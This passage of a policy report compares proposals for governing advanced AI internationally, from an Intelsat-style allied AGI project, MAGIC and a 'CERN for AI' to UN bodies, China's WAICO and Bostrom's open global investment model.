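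Intelsat's rule protected the allies better than MacAskill's two-thirds rule would. It counted only support beyond the largest member's votes, so the United States needed 12.5 points from other members however large its own share was. Under a two-thirds rule, the American share counts towards the total, so the United States would need no allies once it held two-thirds of the votes. If MacAskill's project adopted Intelsat's formula, the United States would need votes from other countries even if companies bought all the equity for sale.

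The allies accepted American dominance on condition that everyone would negotiate a permanent agreement later. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series) took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the member states, holding at least two thirds of the quotas, had approved it. MacAskill's double requirement thus has a precedent in Intelsat itself. The permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979.

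Intelsat then lost business to domestic and regional satellites, and in the 1990s to fibre-optic cables. In July 2001 it transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company, according to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

MacAskill borrows the idea of an interim agreement. His draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This was an easy promise to make for satellites, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. A lead in AGI might grow instead. The United States would then have little reason to accept a cap of 40%, and its partners would have less power to insist on one.

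The comparison with Intelsat has other weaknesses. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and the American military ran its own classified satellites alongside Intelsat. The US government had paid for much of the early satellite research and owned all the country's launch rockets, whereas private companies own frontier AI. But the United States needs its allies more now, since it depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its most advanced chips.

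### Rival designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw training elsewhere above a set amount of compute and order cloud companies to prevent it. They would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, could continue as before. Every country could join and share in the benefits, but only vetted researchers would work on the most advanced models. They would use isolated computers and could go to prison for leaks.

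MAGIC would move much more slowly than MacAskill's project. Its researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and they would stop if they failed. The choice between the two depends on whether members can enforce the ban on everyone else. The consortium has no need to hurry if the ban holds, but if another country trains models in secret, a consortium that has stopped will fall behind. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to such a ban. They also accept that the compute limit would have to fall as better algorithms let developers do more with less.

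Belfield's "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", which appeared online in July 2025, would give the allies less power than MacAskill's project. It resembles the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies share the costs and get access according to what they contribute. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave but would have no votes. The computers would be in the United States. The partnership would not ban private rivals, but it would get the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and pass them on when the next generation arrived. It would begin with a pilot and expand only if the pilot worked.

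Belfield ranks this design above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements. The Manhattan Project, which he also describes, is a discouraging precedent for allies considering a joint project. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of the decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

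Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers" that would include neither the United States nor China. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI talent, data and computers that could not stay at the frontier alone. Without a partnership, they must either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind economically and militarily. Members could contribute money, computers, data or people, and would receive access and licensing rights in proportion. Appointed leaders would run the project, and the member states would oversee them.

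Computing power is the most obvious difficulty. In the incomplete data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in large clusters in October 2025, while the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies had 79,000 between them. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if it built and linked them all, they might fall short of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, though newer chips are more powerful than H100s. Most of the chips would come from American companies, so the US government could still block their supply.

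According to the blueprint, the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier with much less money, and a public partnership could concentrate on reliable models for governments and sensitive industries. Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning work in or come from countries other than the United States and China, a count that would include a Canadian who has spent a whole career in California. The partnership could try to recruit these researchers, but many of them would have to give up very well-paid jobs.

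The partnership would also have to do better than free models. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that when their blueprint appeared, some of these trailed the best closed models by only about three months in certain capabilities. They respond that some licences forbid military use, and that governments may stop companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. This is the strongest part of their argument, because a country that relied on free models would have no fallback if companies stopped releasing them.

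*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper addressed to the G7 by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, supports a similar partnership among like-minded economies, with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research as a first step. Two of its contributors also worked on the blueprint, so its support is not fully independent. It also urges the G7 to shift public investment away from large general-purpose models towards smaller ones for fields such as health and justice. Governments with limited budgets might struggle to fund both the partnership and these smaller models.

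| Design | Members | Who decides | AI development outside the project | Where the computers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | US and eight allies, then others who buy in | Members by weighted vote, with a US majority | Members need approval above 10^27 FLOP | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
| MAGIC | Any country | Not specified | Illegal above a compute limit | One secure site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories |
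| Allied partnership | US, its allies and companies | US government, after consultation | Legal, but last in line for the newest chips | United States |
| Bridge powers | Mid-sized economies without the US or China | Appointed leaders under member states' oversight | No restriction | A few main sites in member countries |

### What a "CERN for AI" would share

Many people call these proposals a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison fits how CERN is funded. Particle accelerators became too expensive for a single university and then for a small country, so European governments pooled their budgets. Each new machine was larger than the last, and the members could decide at each stage whether to continue. Frontier AI also has high fixed costs, and a joint project could grow in stages.

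CERN does not have to keep its main product secret, however. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. Physicists from rival countries can work there because knowing the mass of a particle gives no country a military advantage. Model weights are valuable to companies, armed forces and criminals, and anyone who copies them has the whole product. A frontier AI project that published everything as CERN does would give everyone its most dangerous capabilities, which is why Belfield prefers the comparison with a fighter jet.

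CERN is therefore a better model for sharing computers and safety research than for building AGI. A "CERN for AI" limited to these purposes could admit more countries, perhaps including China, because its results would be safer to share. But it would not change who develops and controls the strongest models.

### Bureaucracy and concentrated power

A project run by many governments could be too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Intelsat took two years to set up, which is quick for an international organisation. But at the pace the UN scientific panel found, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in that time. According to GAO, Intelsat's members eventually decided that a private company could make business decisions faster.

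MacAskill replies that the United States could make daily decisions and consult the other members only on major ones. This would help, but some major decisions are urgent. If a company discovered a dangerous flaw in a deployed model, it could not wait for six governments to approve a replacement. Members would need to agree in advance on emergency powers, such as letting managers withdraw a model at once but not release a new one.

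A joint project would also concentrate power by reducing the number of developers, which Belfield describes as going from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He answers that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few companies, and that legislatures and courts in several countries would watch a public project. But competitors can expose each other's mistakes and give customers alternatives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave development to companies and spread their shares across many countries.

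MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. Suppose each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator. The chance that at least five of them did would be about one in 1,100, compared with one in ten for a project under a single leader. This assumes that the leaders have equal votes, but the United States would have a majority. The coalition's better odds therefore apply only to decisions that need the agreement of other founding countries. The chances may also not be independent, because democracies may decline together.

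### The countries left out

The nine founding countries have roughly 760 million people, about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of humanity, but he doubts that the United States would accept anything broader. The 10% of equity for countries in good standing would bring them income but little influence. He divides half of it equally between countries and half by population, so even India would get only about 1% if every country qualified. A seat on the board requires an investment of more than 1%, so these free shares would not provide one.

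Forethought also defends a coalition of democracies by arguing that going from one dictator to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it offers little to the people who would still have no vote. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Answers about domestic politics are weak evidence of how those countries would vote on AI.

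China's absence would make it harder for the project to achieve its own aims. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on AGI and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The project would not have a monopoly if China kept developing AI, and China's best public models are already close behind American ones. He would invite China to join, but as a non-founding member it would need the project's approval for large training runs, and the United States could block that approval alone. China would probably refuse, as the Soviet Union refused the American Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946.

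China's other choice would be to stay outside in good standing. It would get access to AI products and a share of profits, but it would have no vote and would have to give up frontier training. The members' promise not to use AI against China would be worth little if they had superintelligence and China did not. The project might still be worth having as a check on the United States, but China would have strong reasons to keep racing the project.

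### Why the United States would join

A joint project would offer the United States money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. For now, the money matters least. If the project cost $100 billion, the other eight founders would contribute around $15 billion. Abecassis and colleagues quote an estimate that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Sharing costs would become a serious attraction only if training costs approached MacAskill's figure of $1 trillion.

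The supply of chips is a better reason for a joint project. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could promise to supply the project first and to deny advanced equipment to countries outside it. They could also threaten to withhold equipment from the United States. But an American government can pursue the same goals through Pax Silica, its existing group of supply-chain partners, without giving those partners a vote over training. Belfield points out that threatening the United States would be dangerous for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which rely on it to defend them against China.

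MacAskill's list of threats includes bans on American AI products, a rival "Airbus for AGI", and attacks on data centres. He admits many look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country will soon have superintelligence. He describes one future in which American leaders see AI as about as important as electricity, and another in which they expect it to accelerate its own development dramatically. A joint project is more likely in the second future, but he considers the first more probable.

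Current American policy, which leaves development to private companies, fits the first future better. MacAskill argues that a crisis could change that policy very quickly, so the details should be worked out now. Kennedy accepted the idea of a global satellite network within weeks of the first Soviet manned space flight in April 1961.

### Whether a host state could seize the project

MacAskill fears that the United States might take over the data centres once the project has created AGI. The kill switches and the split weights are meant to prevent this. Neither is in his draft treaty, and he concedes that the United States might reject the switches.

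He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for the weights. This method, from 1979, divides a secret among several holders. For example, the code to a safe can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and the code, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

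To require six of nine founders, the project would use a more complicated curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the key that decrypts the weights, and the other five coefficients are random. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six of these values determine the curve and therefore *s*. Five reveal nothing about *s*, provided the project uses finite-field arithmetic, as cryptographers do.

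Any six of the nine founders could unlock the stored weights, so the allies could do it without the United States. Under the voting rules, no major decision can pass against the American vote. Six allies could use the key to get around that veto and run the model on their own half of the computers. This would give the allies a real check on the United States, which could not unlock the weights without five of them, but it would also give Washington another reason to refuse.

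The larger weakness is that split keys protect weights only in storage. To run a model, a data centre has to decrypt the weights into the memory of its chips, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy them at that point. Special hardware can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip. But the host state would physically possess that hardware for as long as it liked and, if the host were the United States, would also have legal authority over the company that designed the chips. MacAskill proposes split weights only "if technically feasible".

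Intelsat gave all its technical information to its members, but an AGI project could share less. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests giving the founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. This would make it harder for a member or its spies to steal the weights, but would make the members more dependent on the host.

A kill switch works only if the signal reaches the machines, and a government that had planned a seizure would cut the connection first. Engineers could instead design the chips to stop unless they regularly receive a signal from several founders. Cutting the connection would then stop the chips, though the host might still be able to alter them. If a single founder could shut everything down, a hostile government or a hacker in any of the nine countries could stop services that hospitals and banks relied on. Requiring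 several founders to agree to a shutdown would reduce the risk of misuse but slow the response in an emergency.

MacAskill instead proposes, crediting the researcher Lukas Finnveden, that each founder own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy that share. This is easier to enforce, at least for chips on the founder's own territory. But it would not stop a determined American government, which could replace the chips its allies destroyed because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The project's engineers would also probably work for an American company.

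These safeguards could still make a seizure slower and harder to hide, which might deter a government that was unsure of success. They would protect the allies better if the other founders also had working copies of the model on their own territory, because the United States could then not gain sole control by seizing the American data centres. But each extra copy would also increase the risk of theft.

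## The case for a body open to every state

Supporters of a body open to every state object that a joint project run by nine rich countries would leave most of the world's people without a vote. They also doubt that governments will follow rules they had no part in making.

### Why people affected by AI should have a say

The moral argument rests on the all-affected principle from political philosophy, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a factory empties its waste into a river, the people who drink the water downstream should have a say in what it may discharge, even if they live across a border. A company in California that releases a model useful to hackers puts hospital patients in Nairobi at risk, so by the same principle those patients should have a say in the release.

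António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, applied this reasoning to governments in July 2026. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told a conference in Shanghai, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

Without limits, the principle covers too much. American interest rates affect borrowers everywhere, but few people think Kenyans should help choose the board of the US central bank. Some philosophers therefore prefer a narrower principle, under which only people who must obey a decision are entitled to vote on it. American AI law does not bind people in Kenya, so on this view they are not entitled to vote on it.

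The practical difference between the two principles depends on how powerful AI becomes. While AI is an ordinary product, foreign governments can regulate it at home, and the narrower principle requires nothing more. But if superintelligence allowed its owner to dictate to other states, as Forethought fears, their citizens would have to obey that owner whether or not any law said so. Both principles would then support giving those citizens a vote.

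Giving every government a seat is also only a rough way of giving every person a say, since a dictatorship's seat gives its citizens no voice. If each state has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, the 129 least populous members hold two thirds of the votes but have only about 9% of the world's people. Supporters can reply that there is no better way to represent everyone, and that small states would have almost no influence if votes followed population or money.

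The present arrangement is narrow. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, describes the countries most exposed to AI's consequences as having had the least say over the rules. *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, connects this lack of influence to products that work badly outside the West, such as facial recognition that is less accurate on darker skin and translation tools that struggle with languages spoken by hundreds of millions of people. Better training data might fix these faults without a new institution, but companies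 have less reason to collect it for customers who can pay little.

### The common heritage of mankind

Chinese officials and many developing countries say AI should be a global public good. So do some Europeans, including Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's first dialogue on AI. They mostly mean that everyone should be able to use it. International law has a more demanding idea, the common heritage of mankind, under which nobody may own a resource and states manage it together for everyone's benefit.

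Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed this status for the deep seabed in 1967. Companies hoped to mine the metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor, and Pardo feared that the few countries with the technology would take everything. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, made the seabed beyond national waters common heritage, so no state can claim any part of it. An International Seabed Authority licenses mining on behalf of humanity and must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard for developing countries.

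Under the convention, a company that applies for a mining site must propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority then picks one half and reserves it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Since the applicant does not know which half it will keep, it has good reason to divide the area evenly. The original rules also required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equipment elsewhere.

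The United States voted against the convention in April 1982, and President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. He objected to the compulsory sale of technology, to limits on production, and to a voting system that he thought gave America too little influence. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* attributes the American refusal to the lack of weighted voting.

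Voting cannot be the whole explanation, because other governments later met most of Reagan's demands. A 1994 agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits. It also let certain groups of countries block important decisions in the Authority's 36-member council. One group is four large consumers of the minerals, any three of which can block a decision. The agreement reserves one of those four seats for the United States as the largest economy. The US government signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed without the Authority's approval.

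This is a discouraging precedent for AI. About 170 members joined the Authority, but the country best able to act alone stayed out even after getting most of what it argued for. Fewer than 20 states joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, which applied the same idea to the Moon, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The idea of common heritage also fits AI less well than it fits the seabed. Companies already own today's frontier models, so governments would have to buy or seize them to make them common property, whereas nobody owned the seabed when Pardo spoke. Common heritage status would make more sense for superintelligence, since states could agree on the rules before anyone had built it. But the states most likely to build it already know who they are, just as the United States knew in 1982 that its mining companies were ahead.

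AI also differs from the seabed in that model weights can be copied. When one company removes a ton of nickel from the seabed, less remains for the others, so managing the seabed mostly means dividing it. Model weights can serve any number of users at once, but each new copy gives criminals another chance to get them. A common heritage regime for AI would therefore need to limit access as well as share it.

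No major government proposes such a regime. China wants AI to be widely available, but its 2023 initiative also stresses each country's sovereignty over its own AI, and Chinese companies keep ownership of their models.

### The UN's dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Dialogue is a place for governments to share experience and build common approaches, and each has an equal seat. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Companies, universities and civil society groups also took part.

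The Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries, so that these countries can build and govern AI as well as use it. American and Chinese officials also disagreed on basic points at the session. The Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their country's cheap open models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

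Giving every state an equal seat does not ensure equal influence. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting right after the session where participants from civil society, companies and universities asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda and wanted the inclusion of poorer countries to be more than symbolic. Still, more than 500 of the 1,500 written submissions made before the session included a request for the process to continue beyond July.

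The Scientific Panel is meant to give all these governments the same evidence. An independent review selected its members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and answer to no government or company. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel published its first report a week before the Geneva session. Its work is useful to governments that cannot afford to test frontier models themselves, but it cannot order a company to open its models for testing.

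Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, doubts that the UN will produce binding rules. In a commentary on China's new AI organisation (Magliveras (2026)), he argues that neither the Dialogue nor the Assembly's resolutions can create them, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He thinks this leaves an opening for China.

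### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, nor has India.

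*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 16 WAICO members in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. The estimate is too high for population, since the 37 countries have about 3.3 billion people, or 40% of the world. More than two fifths of those people live in China.

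*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents WAICO as an independent organisation that will make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training people in developing countries, matching members that need AI with those that supply it, coordinating rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source AI. None of these involves inspecting, licensing or stopping a developer. Magliveras thinks WAICO could nevertheless adopt binding principles for its members without a new treaty.

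The agreement creates a secretariat and a council in which all members meet once a year. Two thirds of the members must attend for a decision to be valid. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides. Each member has one vote, so China has no more formal power than Dominica, an island state of about 70,000 people.

| Number of members | Members who must attend | Votes needed if only they attend and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Votes that can block |
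|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the minimum for WAICO to start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29, the original signatories | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38, the number reported in November | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras writes that 13 votes could carry a decision among the 29 original signatories, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the minimum is 14 if everyone present votes. Abstentions usually do not count as votes, so they would lower the minimum. The last column of the table assumes that every member votes. China would need 12 allies to block a decision among 38 members, and might easily find them among countries that depend on its technology.

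Members pay annual dues on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. That agency sorts its members into ten classes, with a separate one for the poorest. The council can also consider each country's wealth when it sets the dues. WAICO may earn money from joint projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. The agreement leaves the amounts to later financial rules. If China paid for most of WAICO's activities through donations, other members might be reluctant to vote against it, even with equal votes.

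Any state may apply to join, though the council has to approve each application. A member can leave with a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so, which left WAICO two ratifications short of starting work. Magliveras warns that an organisation with only three members could act with the support of just one, if another abstained and the third stayed away. This should not matter for long if most signatories ratify soon. But if they don't, he thinks WAICO's future will be in doubt.

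### New Delhi, Paris and Bridgetown

Governments also made three broad statements about AI in 2026, none of which is a treaty. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at a summit in India. Its main idea is that people everywhere should share in AI rather than a few controlling it, and one of its seven themes is using AI for social good. Their endorsement is a political promise that no court can enforce. The support of both rivals suggests that the declaration requires little that either was unwilling to do anyway.

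The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched in November, is more specific but has fewer supporters. Signatories promise outside testing of AI models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They accept no deadlines or common limits on risk. The original signatories were six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, the news agency dpa-AFX reported. Unusually, some of the companies that build frontier models have signed, but they can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate.

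Guterres made his own appeal on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, asking governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Under his plan, countries would use the same terms and comparable safety tests, learn from each other's serious incidents, and get help to test AI in local conditions, although national approaches could differ, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. He had also proposed a global fund to build up countries' AI capacity.

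The Bridgetown call does not oblige governments even to attend the talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to win support for them. Guterres's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, warned that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

### Whether an open body could stop a developer

None of these bodies or documents could stop a company from training a dangerous model. The UN Dialogue can publish a summary, but it can't raid a data centre, fine its owner or cut off the electricity, as a government can. An open body would need the cooperation of the government where a developer works to have any effect on that developer, and for nearly all frontier models that means the United States or China.

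The Security Council is the one UN organ that can give orders to states. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, and all UN members must comply with its decisions. But a resolution needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for AI, could therefore use their vetoes to protect their own companies.

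The United States has used its Security Council veto to protect itself from a legal ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

A new treaty could avoid the Security Council by letting members punish violations themselves, as the World Trade Organization does. A country that wins a case there can raise tariffs on the loser. The ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so no single country can veto it. But the United States has obstructed the system by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body. Since December 2019 that body has had too few judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

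Access to markets is a more promising tool, because it needs neither the Security Council nor an international court. Macron argued at Bridgetown that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for selling AI. If most countries followed his advice, a company that refused to let outsiders test its models would lose many customers. But governments put building their own capacity ahead of safety, as the consultations before the Geneva session showed. A health ministry with few doctors may not want to give up a useful model whose developer has broken a testing rule.

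Supporters can point out that international bodies often start weak and gain powers later. When the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, it could inspect little beyond the projects it assisted or that governments volunteered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The stronger system came about because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, although they exempted their own weapons.

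The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists or smaller states, and they could use an existing open body to check compliance. Its members would then be enforcing limits on themselves that the two strongest countries had escaped. An open body could still set common tests and share information about accidents, but it could restrain the leading developers only if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement.

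### Whether WAICO would serve China or its members

Critics expect WAICO to promote China's interests under the name of cooperation. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 thinks WAICO could make China's approach to AI seem normal even if it never replaces other institutions. He thinks this approach uses national sovereignty to justify state control of information and to avoid human rights obligations. An organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards gradually shapes what governments regard as good practice, and its members can then promote the same ideas at the UN.

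Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, expects a less ambitious organisation. She sees WAICO mostly as a framework for work that China already does with individual developing countries. At WAICO's launch, Xi promised training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. She thinks China may gain more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and new users for its AI. Chinese norms would then spread through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt rather than through council decisions, so WAICO's equal votes would offer little protection against this influence.

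Members have practical reasons to accept the risk. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, wants to use AI in farming, renewable energy and digital health care. He also said that joining at the start gives Indonesia a chance to shape WAICO's policies and structure, according to WAM's *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026). An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". Countries that were not invited to write the earlier rules may understandably prefer an organisation with a Chinese bias to no organisation.

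China may also seem the more dependable supplier. Blablová points to sudden changes in American policy, including the restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models. But Beijing has been considering restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. WAICO's members would still depend on China's decisions, and nothing in the organisation's functions would let them overrule a Chinese export ban, though weights they had already downloaded would keep working.

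WAICO's members do not all behave like a Chinese bloc. Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026) reports that Indonesia joined both too, although Reuters names Kazakhstan as the only country known to have done so. Airlangga sees no conflict, because he thinks WAICO deals with applications of AI and Pax Silica with the wider industry, including chips. Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar signed at the start, while their South-East Asian neighbours Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines did not. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes this to their different needs and technology partners and finds no clear regional split.

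The US government may force such countries to choose. The State Department has drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed its statement on AI opportunities, warning that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside" conflicting initiatives. The draft does not name China, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it. China's foreign ministry replied that countries have the right to choose their own partners and AI models (Sajid, 2026, *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*).

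The American threat could increase the dependence on China that it is meant to prevent. If Kazakhstan and Indonesia left WAICO, the remaining members would be more dependent on China and less likely to vote against it. If they stayed and lost their American partnerships, they would become more dependent on China themselves. WAICO has a better chance of serving its members if they can also buy chips and models from countries other than China.

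## The case for wide international ownership of AI companies

Buying shares in an AI company is much easier than founding a treaty organisation, and any government with money can do it. Supporters of wide international ownership therefore want to open AI companies to investors everywhere.

The most developed version is "open global investment", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). By AGI he means AI capable enough to transform the economy, employment and national security. He intends the model for the years before superintelligence, and thinks governance may need a more basic rethink after that.

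Bostrom prefers company law to a new institution because courts and investors have tested it for a long time. He also thinks wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a financial reason to protect the company. Rival states could take a share in its success as an alternative to fighting it. The model is close to current practice, so governments could adopt it without waiting for a treaty or raising huge sums from taxpayers.

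### How the model would work

Bostrom's worked example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", with shares on the stock market. Governments and citizens of other countries, even those the US regards as rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government might help the company get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors. The board would meet more often than most and have more resources to check on managers. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would own a large block of shares.

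In another version, which is closer to the present situation, several companies compete and the government favours none of them. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. A single leader could pause to fix a dangerous model without a rival overtaking it, while competition would lower prices and leave each company with less power.

Every share in AGI Corp would carry the same claim on profits, but class A shares would have one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. The company might reserve classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and allocate some class C shares to founders and other key parties. The US government could also offer the right to buy class C shares in return for cooperation, for example on restricting chip exports.

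Bostrom chose these numbers only as an illustration, but a ratio of 1,000 to 1 has a drastic effect. Suppose that out of every 1,000 shares, 989 are class A, ten are class B and one is class C:

| Class | Shares | Votes | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 989 | 989 | 98.9% | 47.3% |
| B | 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47.9% |

A country that bought class A shares up to the 20% limit would have only 9.6% of the votes, while the owner of the one class C share would have almost half. Who gets that share therefore matters far more than the limit on each country's holdings.

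AGI Corp would put many of its data centres in other countries to discourage the US government from seizing the company. American leaders would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares.

### What other governments could do

Bostrom lists six ways for governments outside the United States to influence the company:

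- They could buy shares and vote.
- They could regulate its products at home and ban it if it broke their rules.
- They could sue it in American courts for neglecting its public purpose, if it were a public benefit corporation (a company with a charter that commits it to a public aim as well as profit).
- They could put diplomatic and economic pressure on the US government.
- They could use any rights they had gained under international agreements on AI.
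- As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory if the United States broke its promises.

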